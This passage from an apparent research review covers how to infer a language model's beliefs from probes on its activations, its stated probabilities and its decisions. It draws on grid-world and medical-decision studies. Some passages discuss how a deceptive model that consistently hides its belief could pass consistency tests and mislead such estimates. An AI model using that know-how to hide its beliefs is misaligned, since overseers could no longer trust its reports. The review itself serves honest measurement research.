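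A probe at the position where the model generates its answer gave a similar result. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect on the answers. The persona seems to have changed the readings and the answers largely through separate mechanisms, so their agreement is weak evidence that the answer expresses a belief.

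Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less certain about the mechanism. He tested only linear probes, and the models may store the relevant belief in a form these probes miss. The experiment also looked at answers given in character, so truth directions could matter more for ordinary answers.

In a related experiment, *When Role Playing Do Models Believe What They Say* tests what probes respond to when a model adopts a persona. It compares falsehoods that people of the persona's era believed with falsehoods on the same topics that they did not believe. A probe that responds only to present-day truth should rate both groups alike. If a probe rates the falsehoods people believed as truer, it is responding at least partly to what the persona would say.

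Personas may also make probes less accurate. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that models represent traits such as assertiveness differently under different personas, which makes probes for these traits work better under some personas than others. If this also applies to truth, a λ chosen with ordinary prompts could give the probe too much weight when the model adopts a persona.

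### Combinations on newer models

Recent studies often ask models to state their confidence instead of reading the probabilities of their answers, but these are different signals. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) measured how well each separates right answers from wrong ones on the question sets SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro. The AUROC was 0.62 to 0.80 for answer probabilities and 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence.

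Probes still often do better than self-reports. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on trivia questions from TriviaQA and reports an AUROC of 0.90 for a probe, compared with 0.74 for the probability the model gave that its answer was correct. For a forecasting model, however, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found almost no difference in AUROC, with 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for stated confidence. The probe was better calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. Rescaling the stated probabilities might achieve much of that improvement without a probe.

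Those studies compare a probe with the model's own answer. Tillman and Mossing (2025) combined the two in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, using a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They asked the model yes-or-no questions about passages and trained a classifier on two numbers: the gap between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No", and the output of a probe. On one task, identifying the model's wrong answers to SimpleQA, probes did much better than the model's own yes or no. The combined classifier roughly matched the better of the two signals.

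One likely reason is that both signals came from the end of the same prompt. The model computes its "Yes" and "No" scores from a later version of the vector that the probe reads, so a trained probe may already capture most of what the scores would add. In the 2023 study, the model's own answer came from a vector before the candidate answer and the probe read one after it, so the two signals could differ more.

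Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found larger gains by combining a self-report with a behavioral signal. The self-report was the amount of doubt in the model's wording, as rated by another model. The behavioral signal was semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning when it is asked several times. A logistic regression on both signals detected false answers better than either one alone in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The change in AUROC from the better single signal ranged from −0.002 to +0.045.

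Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so Ji and colleagues also used probes to predict the uncertainty scores from the question's activations. This took less compute but was often less accurate. On Llama 3.1 8B, the combined detector's AUROC fell from 0.797 to 0.735 on the TriviaQA dataset, from 0.660 to 0.572 on NQ-Open, and only from 0.757 to 0.748 on PopQA.

A signal that is accurate on its own can add almost nothing when combined with another. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) combined stated confidence with a score based on the model's written reasoning. For Google's Gemini on medical questions, stated confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.751 but raised the combined figure by only 0.002, while for Anthropic's Claude on MMLU-Pro it added 0.112. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a mixture of text-based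 signals raised the best AUROC from 0.956 to 0.973 for DeepSeek but lowered it from 0.959 to 0.926 for Claude Sonnet. These differences may be due to chance, since each model answered only 99 questions and DeepSeek got only about nine wrong.

A low correlation also doesn't guarantee that averaging will help, because a signal that is mostly noise will correlate weakly with the probe too. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared confidence signals on five Qwen2.5 models but did not combine them. Stated confidence and a probe had a correlation of 0.086. Two measures of stated confidence, ratings from 0 to 100 and ratings on a five-label scale, also had a correlation of only 0.126, which suggests that stated confidence was itself noisy. The probe also had a different target, since it predicted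 whether the model would answer consistently, and a model can consistently give a wrong answer.

*When Words Fall Short* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined written reasoning and hidden states by training a second full language model, much larger than a probe, to estimate confidence. This estimator takes the question and the response as input and computes a confidence score from its own last hidden state. For Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, its AUROC was 0.757. A version of Qwen trained to state its confidence reached 0.596. When the estimator was given that version's responses, including the self-assessments, its AUROC was 0.753, so the self-assessments brought no visible benefit.

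The AUROC rose to 0.800 when the researchers rewarded Qwen for reasoning that let the estimator judge correctness more accurately, then updated the estimator on the new responses. This was the study's largest gain over the estimator alone on familiar data. The method did not always help on unfamiliar data. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA and tested it on other datasets, the AUROC was 0.737, slightly below the estimator's 0.746.

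Another approach uses a probe to improve the self-report. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) replaced the confidence figures in a model's reasoning with a probe's scores and fine-tuned a model on the edited text. For Qwen3-14B, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.178 to 0.024, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on unfamiliar datasets. Users then get better confidence estimates without access to the activations. But the model has learned to imitate the probe, including its mistakes, so averaging the model's stated confidence with that probe's score would count much of the same evidence twice.

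## Inferring one belief from many answers and decisions

Smolin and Wilder treat a model's stated probabilities and its decisions as noisy measurements of one hidden number, the model's degree of belief. They infer that number from up to sixteen answers about the same case, without using activations.

### Sixteen questions about each case

The cases come from three domains, with 500 in each. In kidney-disease screening, the model reads a patient profile from a US health survey, such as a 70-year-old man with no reported hypertension or diabetes. In Werewolf, a game where players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, it reads the transcript so far and judges one of the players. In social-science forecasting, it reads an experiment's materials and predicts whether people in Condition A gave higher answers on average than people in Condition B.

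Three of the sixteen questions ask how likely the event is: as a number, on a verbal scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice among five ranges. A fourth asks for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve attach explicit stakes to a decision, using three framings and four levels of stakes. At one of these levels, the kidney-disease instructions amount to the following:

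| Framing | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% |
| Costs | Missing a sick patient is twice as costly as screening a healthy one |
| Bet | Win 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point if not |

All three should lead to the same choice. If the probability of disease is p, the bet gains 2p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above one third. With a prize of r points instead of 2, the threshold is 1 / (r + 1). Smolin and Wilder use prizes of 2, 4, 9 and 19 points, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

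### From answers to a degree of belief

The method assumes that each case has a latent variable z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief that the event is true. For each yes-or-no decision j, a logistic formula links z to the chance that the model says yes:

logit P(yes to j | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z)

Here logit(z) is the log-odds, log(z / (1 − z)). The slope βⱼ measures how sharply the decision depends on the belief. It must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ. This value of z is the model's actual threshold for the decision, which may differ from the one in the instructions.

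The stated probability follows a Beta distribution, a standard choice for random numbers between 0 and 1:

stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

The reports average z, and a larger φ keeps them closer to z. For example, when z is 0.6 and φ is 10, the reports have a standard deviation of about 0.15. The verbal scale and the five ranges use a version of the logistic formula for ordered categories.

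These formulas are deliberately simple. If they could take any form, a single number could encode arbitrary behavior, and good predictions would be weak evidence about what the model believes.

Smolin and Wilder fit the formulas separately for each model and domain, using about 64% of the cases. They don't know z for these cases, so they average over all its possible values, weighted by a prior distribution that they estimate at the same time. They choose the parameters that make the observed answers most probable. Another 16% of the cases tell them when to stop fitting, and the last 20% are for testing. For a test case, they keep the parameters fixed and apply Bayes' rule:

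P(z | answers) ∝ P(z) × P(answer 1 | z) × P(answer 2 | z) × …

The product assumes that the answers are conditionally independent once z is fixed.

### Updating on a stated 60% and a refused bet

This example uses invented parameters and allows only four values of z, which are equally likely at the start. The model's stated probability that a patient has kidney disease is 60%, and φ is 10. In a separate prompt, the model refuses the bet that wins 2 points or loses 1. The model's actual threshold for this bet is the correct 33.3%, and the slope β is 2.

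| Degree of belief z | Prior | After the stated 60% | Chance of refusing the bet | After the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 1.6% | 80% | 7.9% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 24.8% | 36% | 55.6% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 55.7% | 10% | 34.8% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 17.9% | 1.5% | 1.7% |

The average of z rises from 0.50 to 0.58 after the stated probability and falls to 0.46 after the refusal. The two answers are compatible, because a model with a belief of 0.6 would still refuse this bet one time in ten. But the combination is more likely if the belief is closer to 0.4 and the stated probability was somewhat high.

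How far the refusal lowers the average depends on how the model usually bets. If the model had accepted this bet in the training cases only when z was above 0.6, the refusal would be less surprising, and the average would fall only to 0.52.

The inferred belief also predicts decisions the observer has not seen. For example, a model with the correct threshold of 20% for a 4-point prize would have an 88% chance of accepting that bet, given the probabilities in the last column and the same slope.

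### How well one number predicts the answers

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They inferred z from the three probability reports and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success with the concordance index, which extends AUROC to outcomes with more than two values. Capable models reached 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variance in their answers. Smaller models did much worse.

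For the most capable models, the predictions were also accurate in new settings. The researchers fitted a shared formula on two of the three framings, or two of the three domains, and tested it on the third, and AUROC stayed close to 1. Accuracy fell much more for weaker models, so predicting them requires examples from the particular setting.

A single question recovers most of this. To compare it with the full inference, Smolin and Wilder used concordance above chance:

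share = (C_one − 0.5) / (C_all − 0.5)

C_one is the concordance when z comes only from the stated numerical probability, and C_all is the concordance when z comes from all the answers except the one being predicted. For the best models, the share is over 90%. If C_all were 0.90, a share of 90% would mean that C_one was 0.86. Asking a strong model for its probability once may therefore be enough for ordinary questions. A weak model's stated probability summarizes its belief less well, and that belief is only loosely connected to the model's decisions.

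Weaker models also show framing effects. They often need a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction that names a probability. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain this difference, so it need not be irrational. The strongest model's thresholds were close to the instructed ones in all three framings.

A model can be predictable without following its instructions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models often state their uncertainty accurately but act as if mistakes hardly matter, even when the penalties are severe. Smolin and Wilder's method could still describe such a model well by fitting thresholds that barely change with the penalties.

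The method defines z as the average stated probability, so it cannot directly show whether all of a model's reports are too low. Suppose a model halves its odds whenever it states a probability but bets on its real belief. Its threshold for the 2-point bet would then appear to be 20% instead of 33.3%. A model that reports accurately but favors risky bets could produce the same pattern.

Good predictions also don't show what z represents. It might be a general impression of how sick the patient looks, which influences every answer. On an interpretationist view, there is a good case for calling such an impression a belief if it guides reports and bets in this way. Smolin and Wilder accept that a skeptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

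### The belief of a model and the belief in one conversation

A model that reasons about the same patient twice may reach different conclusions. Smolin and Wilder studied this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, using 30 cases from each domain. For each case, they sampled five reasoning texts and asked for a probability five times after each. Differences between the reasoning texts accounted for about half the variance in the probabilities for a given case.

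If one text led to answers around 20% and another to answers around 50%, a single figure of 35% would describe neither conversation well, but it could still be a useful summary of what the model tends to believe about that patient.

In a second experiment, the researchers collected all sixteen answers after each of 20 reasoning texts per case. Answers that followed one text usually helped predict answers that followed another, so a model tends to hold some of the same beliefs in different conversations. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when both sets of answers followed the same text.

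In the main experiment, every prompt asked the model to reason before answering, so each of the sixteen answers followed a different reasoning text. The resulting z is therefore closer to the model's general belief than to its belief in any one conversation. To learn what an agent believed when it took a particular action, an investigator would need to copy its conversation up to that point and ask each question in a separate copy.

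### Do decisions contain information that the report leaves out?

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed a test for whether a reported probability could be the belief behind a model's decisions. If it is, the report should contain everything the model used to judge the outcome. Once an observer knows the report, the action should give no further information about the truth:

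P(truth | report, action) = P(truth | report)

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. The reported probabilities are perfectly calibrated for these patients. The model diagnoses heart disease in 40 patients, of whom 20 have it, and clears the other 60, of whom 10 have it. The illness rate is 50% among the diagnosed patients and 17% among the cleared ones, so the decisions must use information that the reported probabilities leave out.

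The test does not require knowing the model's preferences. A cautious model may diagnose fewer patients than a bold one, but among patients with the same reported probability, neither model's diagnoses should separate the sick from the healthy. The proof covers a broad class of roughly rational decision-makers, including those who sometimes choose at random, as long as their preferences depend only on the action and the outcome.

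Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks, which covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. Each task had 200 cases, with five repetitions. The models stated the probability of the condition in one conversation and chose in another whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. All sixteen combinations of model and task failed the test.

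The researchers measured the size of the failures by predicting the true condition from the report alone, then from the report and action together. Adding the action reduced prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the other models, though the averages for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and for DeepSeek were too uncertain to rule out zero. Consistent with the heart-disease example, recalibrating the reports did not fix the problem.

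A model's decisions may help predict the truth even after accounting for its reported probabilities. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model was hiding something, because some of the extra information may be due to noise in its reports. When the same case was repeated, the reported probabilities had an average standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If each report is a noisy reading of a belief, a decision from another conversation is a second reading, and two readings predict the truth better than one.

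Smolin and Wilder ran a related check using z instead of the single report, which should reduce noise. For highly capable models, the remaining link between decisions and the truth was small, below 5% on their relative scale. This test is easier to pass, though, because they inferred z from all sixteen answers, including the decision they were checking.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether higher reported probabilities lead to more decisions that suit a sick patient. Nine of the sixteen combinations clearly showed this pattern, six were consistent with a weaker version, and one, Llama on fever, violated it. Passing both tests means that some roughly rational agent could hold the reported beliefs and act as the model did. It does not prove that the model holds them, because a sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

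Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used synthetic problems in which the correct probability and the stakes are both known. This let them split the cost of a bad decision into two parts:

total loss = loss from the reported belief + loss from not acting on it

The second part of the loss can be negative. Suppose the true probability is 50%, the model reports 25%, and it accepts the bet that wins 2 points or loses 1. If it had acted on its report, it would have refused the bet and forgone 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points on average. The first part of the loss is therefore 0.5, the second is −0.5, and the total is zero. The model acted better than its report implied, perhaps because it used a different belief when it chose.

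A mismatch between a model's answers and its decisions may also reflect poor decision-making. When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probabilities directly, it reliably chose the best action with medium reasoning, but only 87% to 90% of the time without reasoning. Refusing a good bet is therefore weaker evidence about a model's beliefs when the model answers without reasoning.

Training can improve beliefs and decisions separately. In the same study, rewarding accurate probabilities did not necessarily improve decisions, and rewarding good decisions improved them without a corresponding improvement in the stated probabilities. After such training, researchers would have to refit the links between z and the answers, and one z might no longer describe both the stated probabilities and the decisions.

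### The amount of evidence behind a belief

Two beliefs can have the same z and still respond differently to new evidence. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen 20 heads in 40 should both put the chance of another head at 50%. If they had no initial view about the coin, the right estimate after k heads in n tosses is

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Now both see 16 more tosses, 12 of them heads. The first person's estimate should rise to 14/20, or 70%, and the second person's to 33/58, or 57%.

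Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current estimate the content of a belief and the amount of new evidence it can balance its weight. They measure weight by adding m new observations and checking how far the final estimate depends on the old evidence (a) and on the new (S):

w = m × a / S

Suppose that after 16 new tosses, a 10-point difference in the old share of heads changes the estimate by 6 points, and the same difference in the new share changes it by 2 points. The old belief then has the same weight as 16 × 6/2 = 48 tosses.

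The researchers gave models either a list of 64 coin tosses or a count of the heads and tails. Both contain the same evidence about the coin, so they should have the same weight. The researchers picked cases where the two estimates agreed within 2 percentage points, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In five of the six models tested this way, the estimates moved apart, with one moving 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other. The count-based estimate moved further in four of these models, and the list-based estimate moved further in the fifth.

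Nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters gave the 64 tosses as much weight as 20 to 53 new tosses when they were presented as a list, and as much as 9 to 151 when they were presented as a summary. The largest models were no closer to the correct 64. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote out the counts, they gave both forms as much weight as 58 to 67 new tosses. Li and colleagues propose that a model estimates the weight of its evidence each time from the text it rereads, rather than keeping a running count.

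Smolin and Wilder's z captures only the content of a belief, not its weight. They found no improvement from adding a second latent variable, but this does not show that weight is unimportant, because all sixteen questions concern the same evidence and can't show how the model would respond to more. Researchers could measure weight by adding new information to copies of a case and inferring z again.

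The coin experiments also raise doubts about using one z for smaller models, because two ways of asking about the coin would give different values of z. Llama 3.1 8B's prediction of the next toss closely followed a list of past tosses, but its answer to a question about the expected number of heads hardly did. When the prompt instead stated the coin's probability of heads, the answer about the expected number followed that probability, but the next-toss prediction did not.

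### Adding a probe as a seventeenth observation

Smolin and Wilder's method has room for an activation probe, although they did not include one. One possible extension treats the probe's raw score s, before its conversion into a probability, as another noisy reading of z:

s = γ + δ · logit(z) + noise

Researchers would estimate γ, δ and the size of the noise along with the other parameters. They would then include the probability of the observed score at each value of z as another factor in Bayes' rule.

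In the kidney-disease example, the stated 60% and the refused bet gave an average belief of 0.46. Suppose γ is 0, δ is 1 and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1. A probe score of 1.39, the log-odds of 80%, would then raise the average to 0.54. The average stays well below 80% because the score is noisy, and the stated 60% and the refused bet still count.

The update double-counts any errors that the probe shares with the other answers. If researchers read the activations at the end of the same reasoning text that produced the stated probability, any chance error in that reasoning affects both the probe reading and the stated probability. Taking the probe reading from a separate run would avoid this.

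Yamin and colleagues point out that training labels, such as which patients had kidney disease, bring outside information into a probe. Training the probe on the model's own stated probabilities would avoid this, but the probe would then largely repeat one of the sixteen answers.

Researchers would then have to check whether the probe improves predictions of decisions in new cases. The gain may be small for strong models on ordinary questions, since their stated probabilities already predict their decisions well. A probe could help more with weaker models, if its score predicts their decisions better than their stated probabilities do.

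The closest precedent is *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), which examines when four models decline to answer multiple-choice questions. The probability a model assigned to its chosen answer and the confidence it stated each helped predict whether it would decline, even after controlling for the other. In Gemma 3 27B, probes on activations just before the answer explained up to 58% of the variance in assigned probability and 39% in stated confidence. After controlling for the activations, each measure added almost nothing to predictions of the other.

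Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the internal state has more than one dimension of confidence. Smolin and Wilder found no benefit from a second dimension, but their questions were about outside events, not the correctness of the model's own answers. If a probe measures a part of the model's confidence that the sixteen answers don't share, making the probe's output depend on the same z as the answers could worsen the estimate. Researchers should therefore compare one and two latent variables again after adding the probe.

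A probe may also read information that no longer affects what the model does, and a good probe score would not reveal this. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sequences from a known random process, then fine-tuned them on a task that rewarded only part of what they had learned. After supervised fine-tuning, some of the unrewarded information was still 98% as readable as before, but the models' decisions were only 15% as sensitive to the unrewarded information.

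Researchers can check this by altering the activations and seeing whether decisions change. Kumaran and colleagues added a direction associated with high or low confidence to Gemma's activations. The model declined 28% of questions without the intervention, 7% with the strongest push toward high confidence and 67% with the strongest push toward low confidence. For a seventeenth observation, researchers could move the activations along the probe's direction and test whether all thirteen decisions shift as a change in z would predict. If only the stated probability moved, the probe would be measuring something specific to reporting.

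Handling deception would require a larger change to the method. A model that consistently hides its belief could give sixteen answers that all fit the same false z. The formula would count them as sixteen independent pieces of evidence and give them far more weight than a single probe that pointed to a different belief. To prevent this, the method would need a second latent variable for whether the model is being honest, and researchers would need known cases of deception to estimate how each answer changes when the model is dishonest.

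## Comparing decoded beliefs with actions in a grid world

Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's beliefs from its answers and decisions alone. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) decoded beliefs from a model's activations and checked whether its actions were consistent with them. They did not combine the activations and actions into one estimate of the model's beliefs.

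The researchers had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b move through a 9-by-9 grid written out as text. A locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the model had to fetch a key first. At each step, the prompt showed the whole grid, including the model's position, and stated whether the model held the key. The model reasoned and then output LEFT, RIGHT, UP or DOWN. Walking into a wall left it where it was. The researchers recorded 200 runs, with 3,194 decisions in total. They also had the model choose an action without reasoning, to compare its choices before and after reasoning.

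### Estimating beliefs and values

A state in this game consists of the model's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. The grid allows 142 states. Okcu and colleagues trained a probe for each of the three parts and multiplied the probes' outputs to get a probability for every state. The probes read the last three tokens of the prompt for the belief before reasoning, and the last three tokens of the reasoning text for the belief after it.

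To judge whether an action suits a belief, an observer also needs to know what the model is trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning infers this from the model's choices. In the version used here, every state has a value g, which is a weighted sum of the model's average activations in that state. The chance of an action depends on the value of the state it leads to. If T(s, a) is the state that follows when the model takes action a in state s, then

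P(a | s) = exp(g(T(s, a))) / Σ exp(g(T(s, a′)))

where the sum runs over the four actions. If there were only two actions, leading to states worth 4 and 1, the model would choose the first with a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or 95%. The researchers picked the weights that made the observed choices most probable. They fitted one set of values to the choices made without reasoning and another to the choices made after it.

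### Splitting regret into two parts

The regret of an action is the difference between the value of the best available next state and the value of the one the model chose. An observer who is unsure of the state can average the regret over the decoded belief. Writing Q(s, a) for the value of the state that action a leads to, and E for an average weighted by the belief, the expected regret is

Δ = E[max Q(s, a′)] − E[Q(s, a)]

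The first term assumes that the model could pick a different action for each possible state. A model that doesn't know its state has to settle on one action, and the best it can expect from that is max E[Q(s, a′)]. Subtracting and adding this quantity splits the regret in two:

R = max E[Q(s, a′)] − E[Q(s, a)]

I = E[max Q(s, a′)] − max E[Q(s, a′)]

R is the belief-action gap, the value lost by not taking the best single action under the belief. I is the value of perfect state information, the model's expected gain from learning its state before choosing an action. Neither can be negative, and Δ = R + I.

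In this invented example, a probe gives a 70% chance that the model is in cell A and a 30% chance that it is in cell B.

| Action | Value from A | Value from B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP | 4 | 0 | 2.8 |
| RIGHT | 1 | 5 | 2.2 |

The model goes RIGHT, which has an expected value of 2.2. UP has an expected value of 2.8, so R is 2.8 − 2.2 = 0.6. With full information about its cell, the model could go UP from A and RIGHT from B, for an average of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.3. I is therefore 4.3 − 2.8 = 1.5, and the expected regret is R + I = 2.1.

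### Before and after reasoning

Reasoning reduced the belief-action gap by 43%, but expected regret fell by only 15% because the value of perfect information rose. The table gives averages before and after reasoning. Entropy measures how widely the decoded belief spreads over the possible states.

| Decisions | Expected regret Δ | Belief-action gap R | Value of information I | Entropy of the belief |
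|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,194 | 0.681 → 0.582 | 0.467 → 0.268 | 0.214 → 0.314 | 1.494 → 2.085 |
| 2,465 with all probes correct | 0.676 → 0.554 | 0.514 → 0.288 | 0.163 → 0.266 | 1.106 → 1.811 |
| 762 in states new to the probes | 0.700 → 0.670 | 0.316 → 0.199 | 0.384 → 0.472 | 2.788 → 3.020 |

After reasoning, the model's actions fit the decoded belief better, even though that belief is more diffuse. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the model's estimate of its state more precise.

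One possible reason is that the activations at the end of the reasoning mostly serve to produce the next action. In half of the decisions the researchers tracked, the model's preferred action had settled by the midpoint of the reasoning, so by the end the model may have little use for its exact position. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same shift in gpt-oss-20b on similar grids. The accuracy of the map they decoded from its activations fell from 75% to 60% during reasoning, while their accuracy at decoding the next action rose from 41.5% to 66.5%.

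The other reason is that a less certain belief brings the actions closer in expected value, so a poor choice loses less. Suppose the probe in the example had put the chance of cell A at 90% instead of 70%. UP would then be worth 3.6 and RIGHT 1.4, so going RIGHT would give an R of 2.2 and an I of 0.5. At 70%, R is 0.6 and I is 1.5, although the model's action and values are the same.

The averages also fit this explanation, because R is lowest for the states that were new to the probes, where the decoded belief is most diffuse. Researchers could separate the two explanations by using the same belief and values to score both the action chosen without reasoning and the action chosen after it. Any remaining difference in R would have to come from the actions.

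### How far the probes and values can be trusted

On states new to the probes, the location probe's top choice was the correct cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it. Random guessing among the 39 open cells would be right 2.6% of the time. The probe's top choice was at most one step from the correct cell 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after it.

The researchers had trained the probes on the other 2,432 decisions, using the true states as labels. All three probes were correct in at least 97% of these decisions, both before and after reasoning, but accuracy on training examples is weak evidence of what the model believed. The averages over all 3,194 decisions mostly reflect these examples.

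The model probably had more information about its position than the probes recovered, since the prompt showed the whole grid. In 15 states, Okcu and colleagues asked the model whether each neighboring cell was a wall, and it answered correctly every time. Probes on its activations after it had reasoned were right 73% to 93% of the time, depending on the direction. A high value of I may therefore reflect the probe's uncertainty instead of the model's.

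The value model also predicts actions poorly. In states it had not been fitted on, it predicted 29.2% of the actions chosen without reasoning and 45.2% of those chosen after reasoning. When the decoded belief is certain and correct, R is above zero whenever the value model ranks another action above the one the language model took, so every such misprediction counts as inconsistency. In the invented example, if going RIGHT from cell A were worth 4 to the language model instead of 1, RIGHT would have been its best action and R would be zero.

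So part of the fall in R may come from the value model fitting the later choices better. The two sets of values could also be on different scales, which would make 0.467 and 0.268 hard to compare. Okcu and colleagues found that R still fell when they varied how sharply the choices depend on the values. But changing that setting mainly rescales both sets of values together, so it does not test whether their scales match.

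Better fitting would not entirely remove the problem, because many different reward functions can explain the same behavior (Ng and Russell, 2000, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*). Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone cannot separate an agent's goals from its way of pursuing them. A model that walks into a wall might be trying to reach the goal and choosing badly, or it might want to stay where it is, in which case the move was a good choice. Preferring the simpler explanation does not reliably identify the right one. Any method that infers goals from behavior also has to assume how goals lead to actions, and a wrong assumption can distort the inferred goals (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

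R therefore measures the mismatch between a decoded belief, a set of inferred values and an action. A large R could mean that the model failed to act on its belief, or that the probe or the value model was wrong.

Arghal and colleagues assumed that the model wanted to reach the goal by the shortest route, as it had been instructed to do, so they did not have to fit its values. On average, 82.5% of its actions were optimal on the map decoded from its activations, compared with about 87% on the true grid. If the model had been acting on the decoded map, that map should explain its actions at least as well as the true grid does. It explains them less well, which suggests that the probe lost some of what the model knew.

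The test that Yamin and colleagues developed for stated probabilities would not need a value model either. Researchers could apply it to decoded beliefs by checking whether an action provides any information about the model's true position beyond what the decoded belief provides. A belief as imprecise as the one decoded after reasoning would probably fail the test.

### Correct reports and wrong moves

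Some evidence for a gap between belief and action does not depend on probes or inferred values. In three decisions, the model walked into a wall, but each time it correctly reported that this direction was blocked when the researchers asked it separately about the same grid.

Okcu and colleagues selected these cases from the model's failures, so the cases do not show how common such mistakes are. A direct question may also have led the model to check a cell it had overlooked when choosing its move. For this reason, the researchers analyzed all reports separately and did not use them to calculate R.

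In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a model had to calculate a score for each option in a game of chance and then choose the option with the highest score. Its reasoning identified the right option 89% of the time, but it often chose a different one. The reasoning and the choice appeared in the same response, so a separate question can't have prompted the correct reasoning.

In the grid world, the model's preferred action also changed without any visible correction of its beliefs. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points, asked about the four neighboring cells, the key and the door, and recorded which action the model would choose. The preferred action changed 682 times. Only 14 of these changes coincided with any of the six answers changing from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The model switched from an optimal action to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of these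 cases all six answers stayed correct. But the questions did not cover the route to the key or the goal, so the model's belief about which route was shorter could have changed without affecting any of the answers.

### Information that is present but not used

A probe may read information that the model hardly uses, as Ghosh's truth probes did. Such information can be left over from earlier processing, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

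What a probe reads from a model's activations can differ greatly from what the model does. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 medical messages, 144 of which described dangerous situations, to Qwen 2.5 7B. A probe separated dangerous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model flagged only 45% of the dangerous ones. The strongest of their edits to its activations corrected 24% of the misses. However, a physician had written 132 of the dangerous messages for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patients. The probe may have partly learned to tell the two sources apart, in which case the model had less unused knowledge than the AUROC suggests.

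A model can also use only part of the direction a probe finds. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke a truth probe's direction in Google's Gemma 2 9B into smaller features and removed some of them from the activations. Removing features that mattered to the probe but not to the model's output changed 6% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that mattered to both changed 13% to 27%, depending on how many they removed, and removing random features changed 1%.

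The reverse can also happen. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied models that count objects in images and found activations that influenced the answer even though probes could barely read the count from them. A probe's poor accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks or ignores the information.

### Changing the reasoning text and the activations

To find out what determines the model's choice, Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different action. The model then gave the action from the inserted reasoning an average probability of 60% to 67%, compared with 13% to 17% for the action it had originally chosen for the prompt. The inserted reasoning could have changed what the model believed about the grid as well as what it planned to do, so this experiment does not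 show which change mattered.

Adding one sentence claiming that the model's second choice was the correct move often made the model switch to it. When the model had assigned a probability below 70% to the action it would otherwise have taken, it always switched. At 95% or above, it still switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the preferred action in only 9.6% of cases.

Editing activations had much less effect. The researchers edited them at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a probe could predict fairly well how decided the model was. Adding a direction associated with a particular action made the model choose that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of equal size. Replacing all the activations at these tokens in a single layer with those from another decision redirected 20.8% of choices at the best layer.

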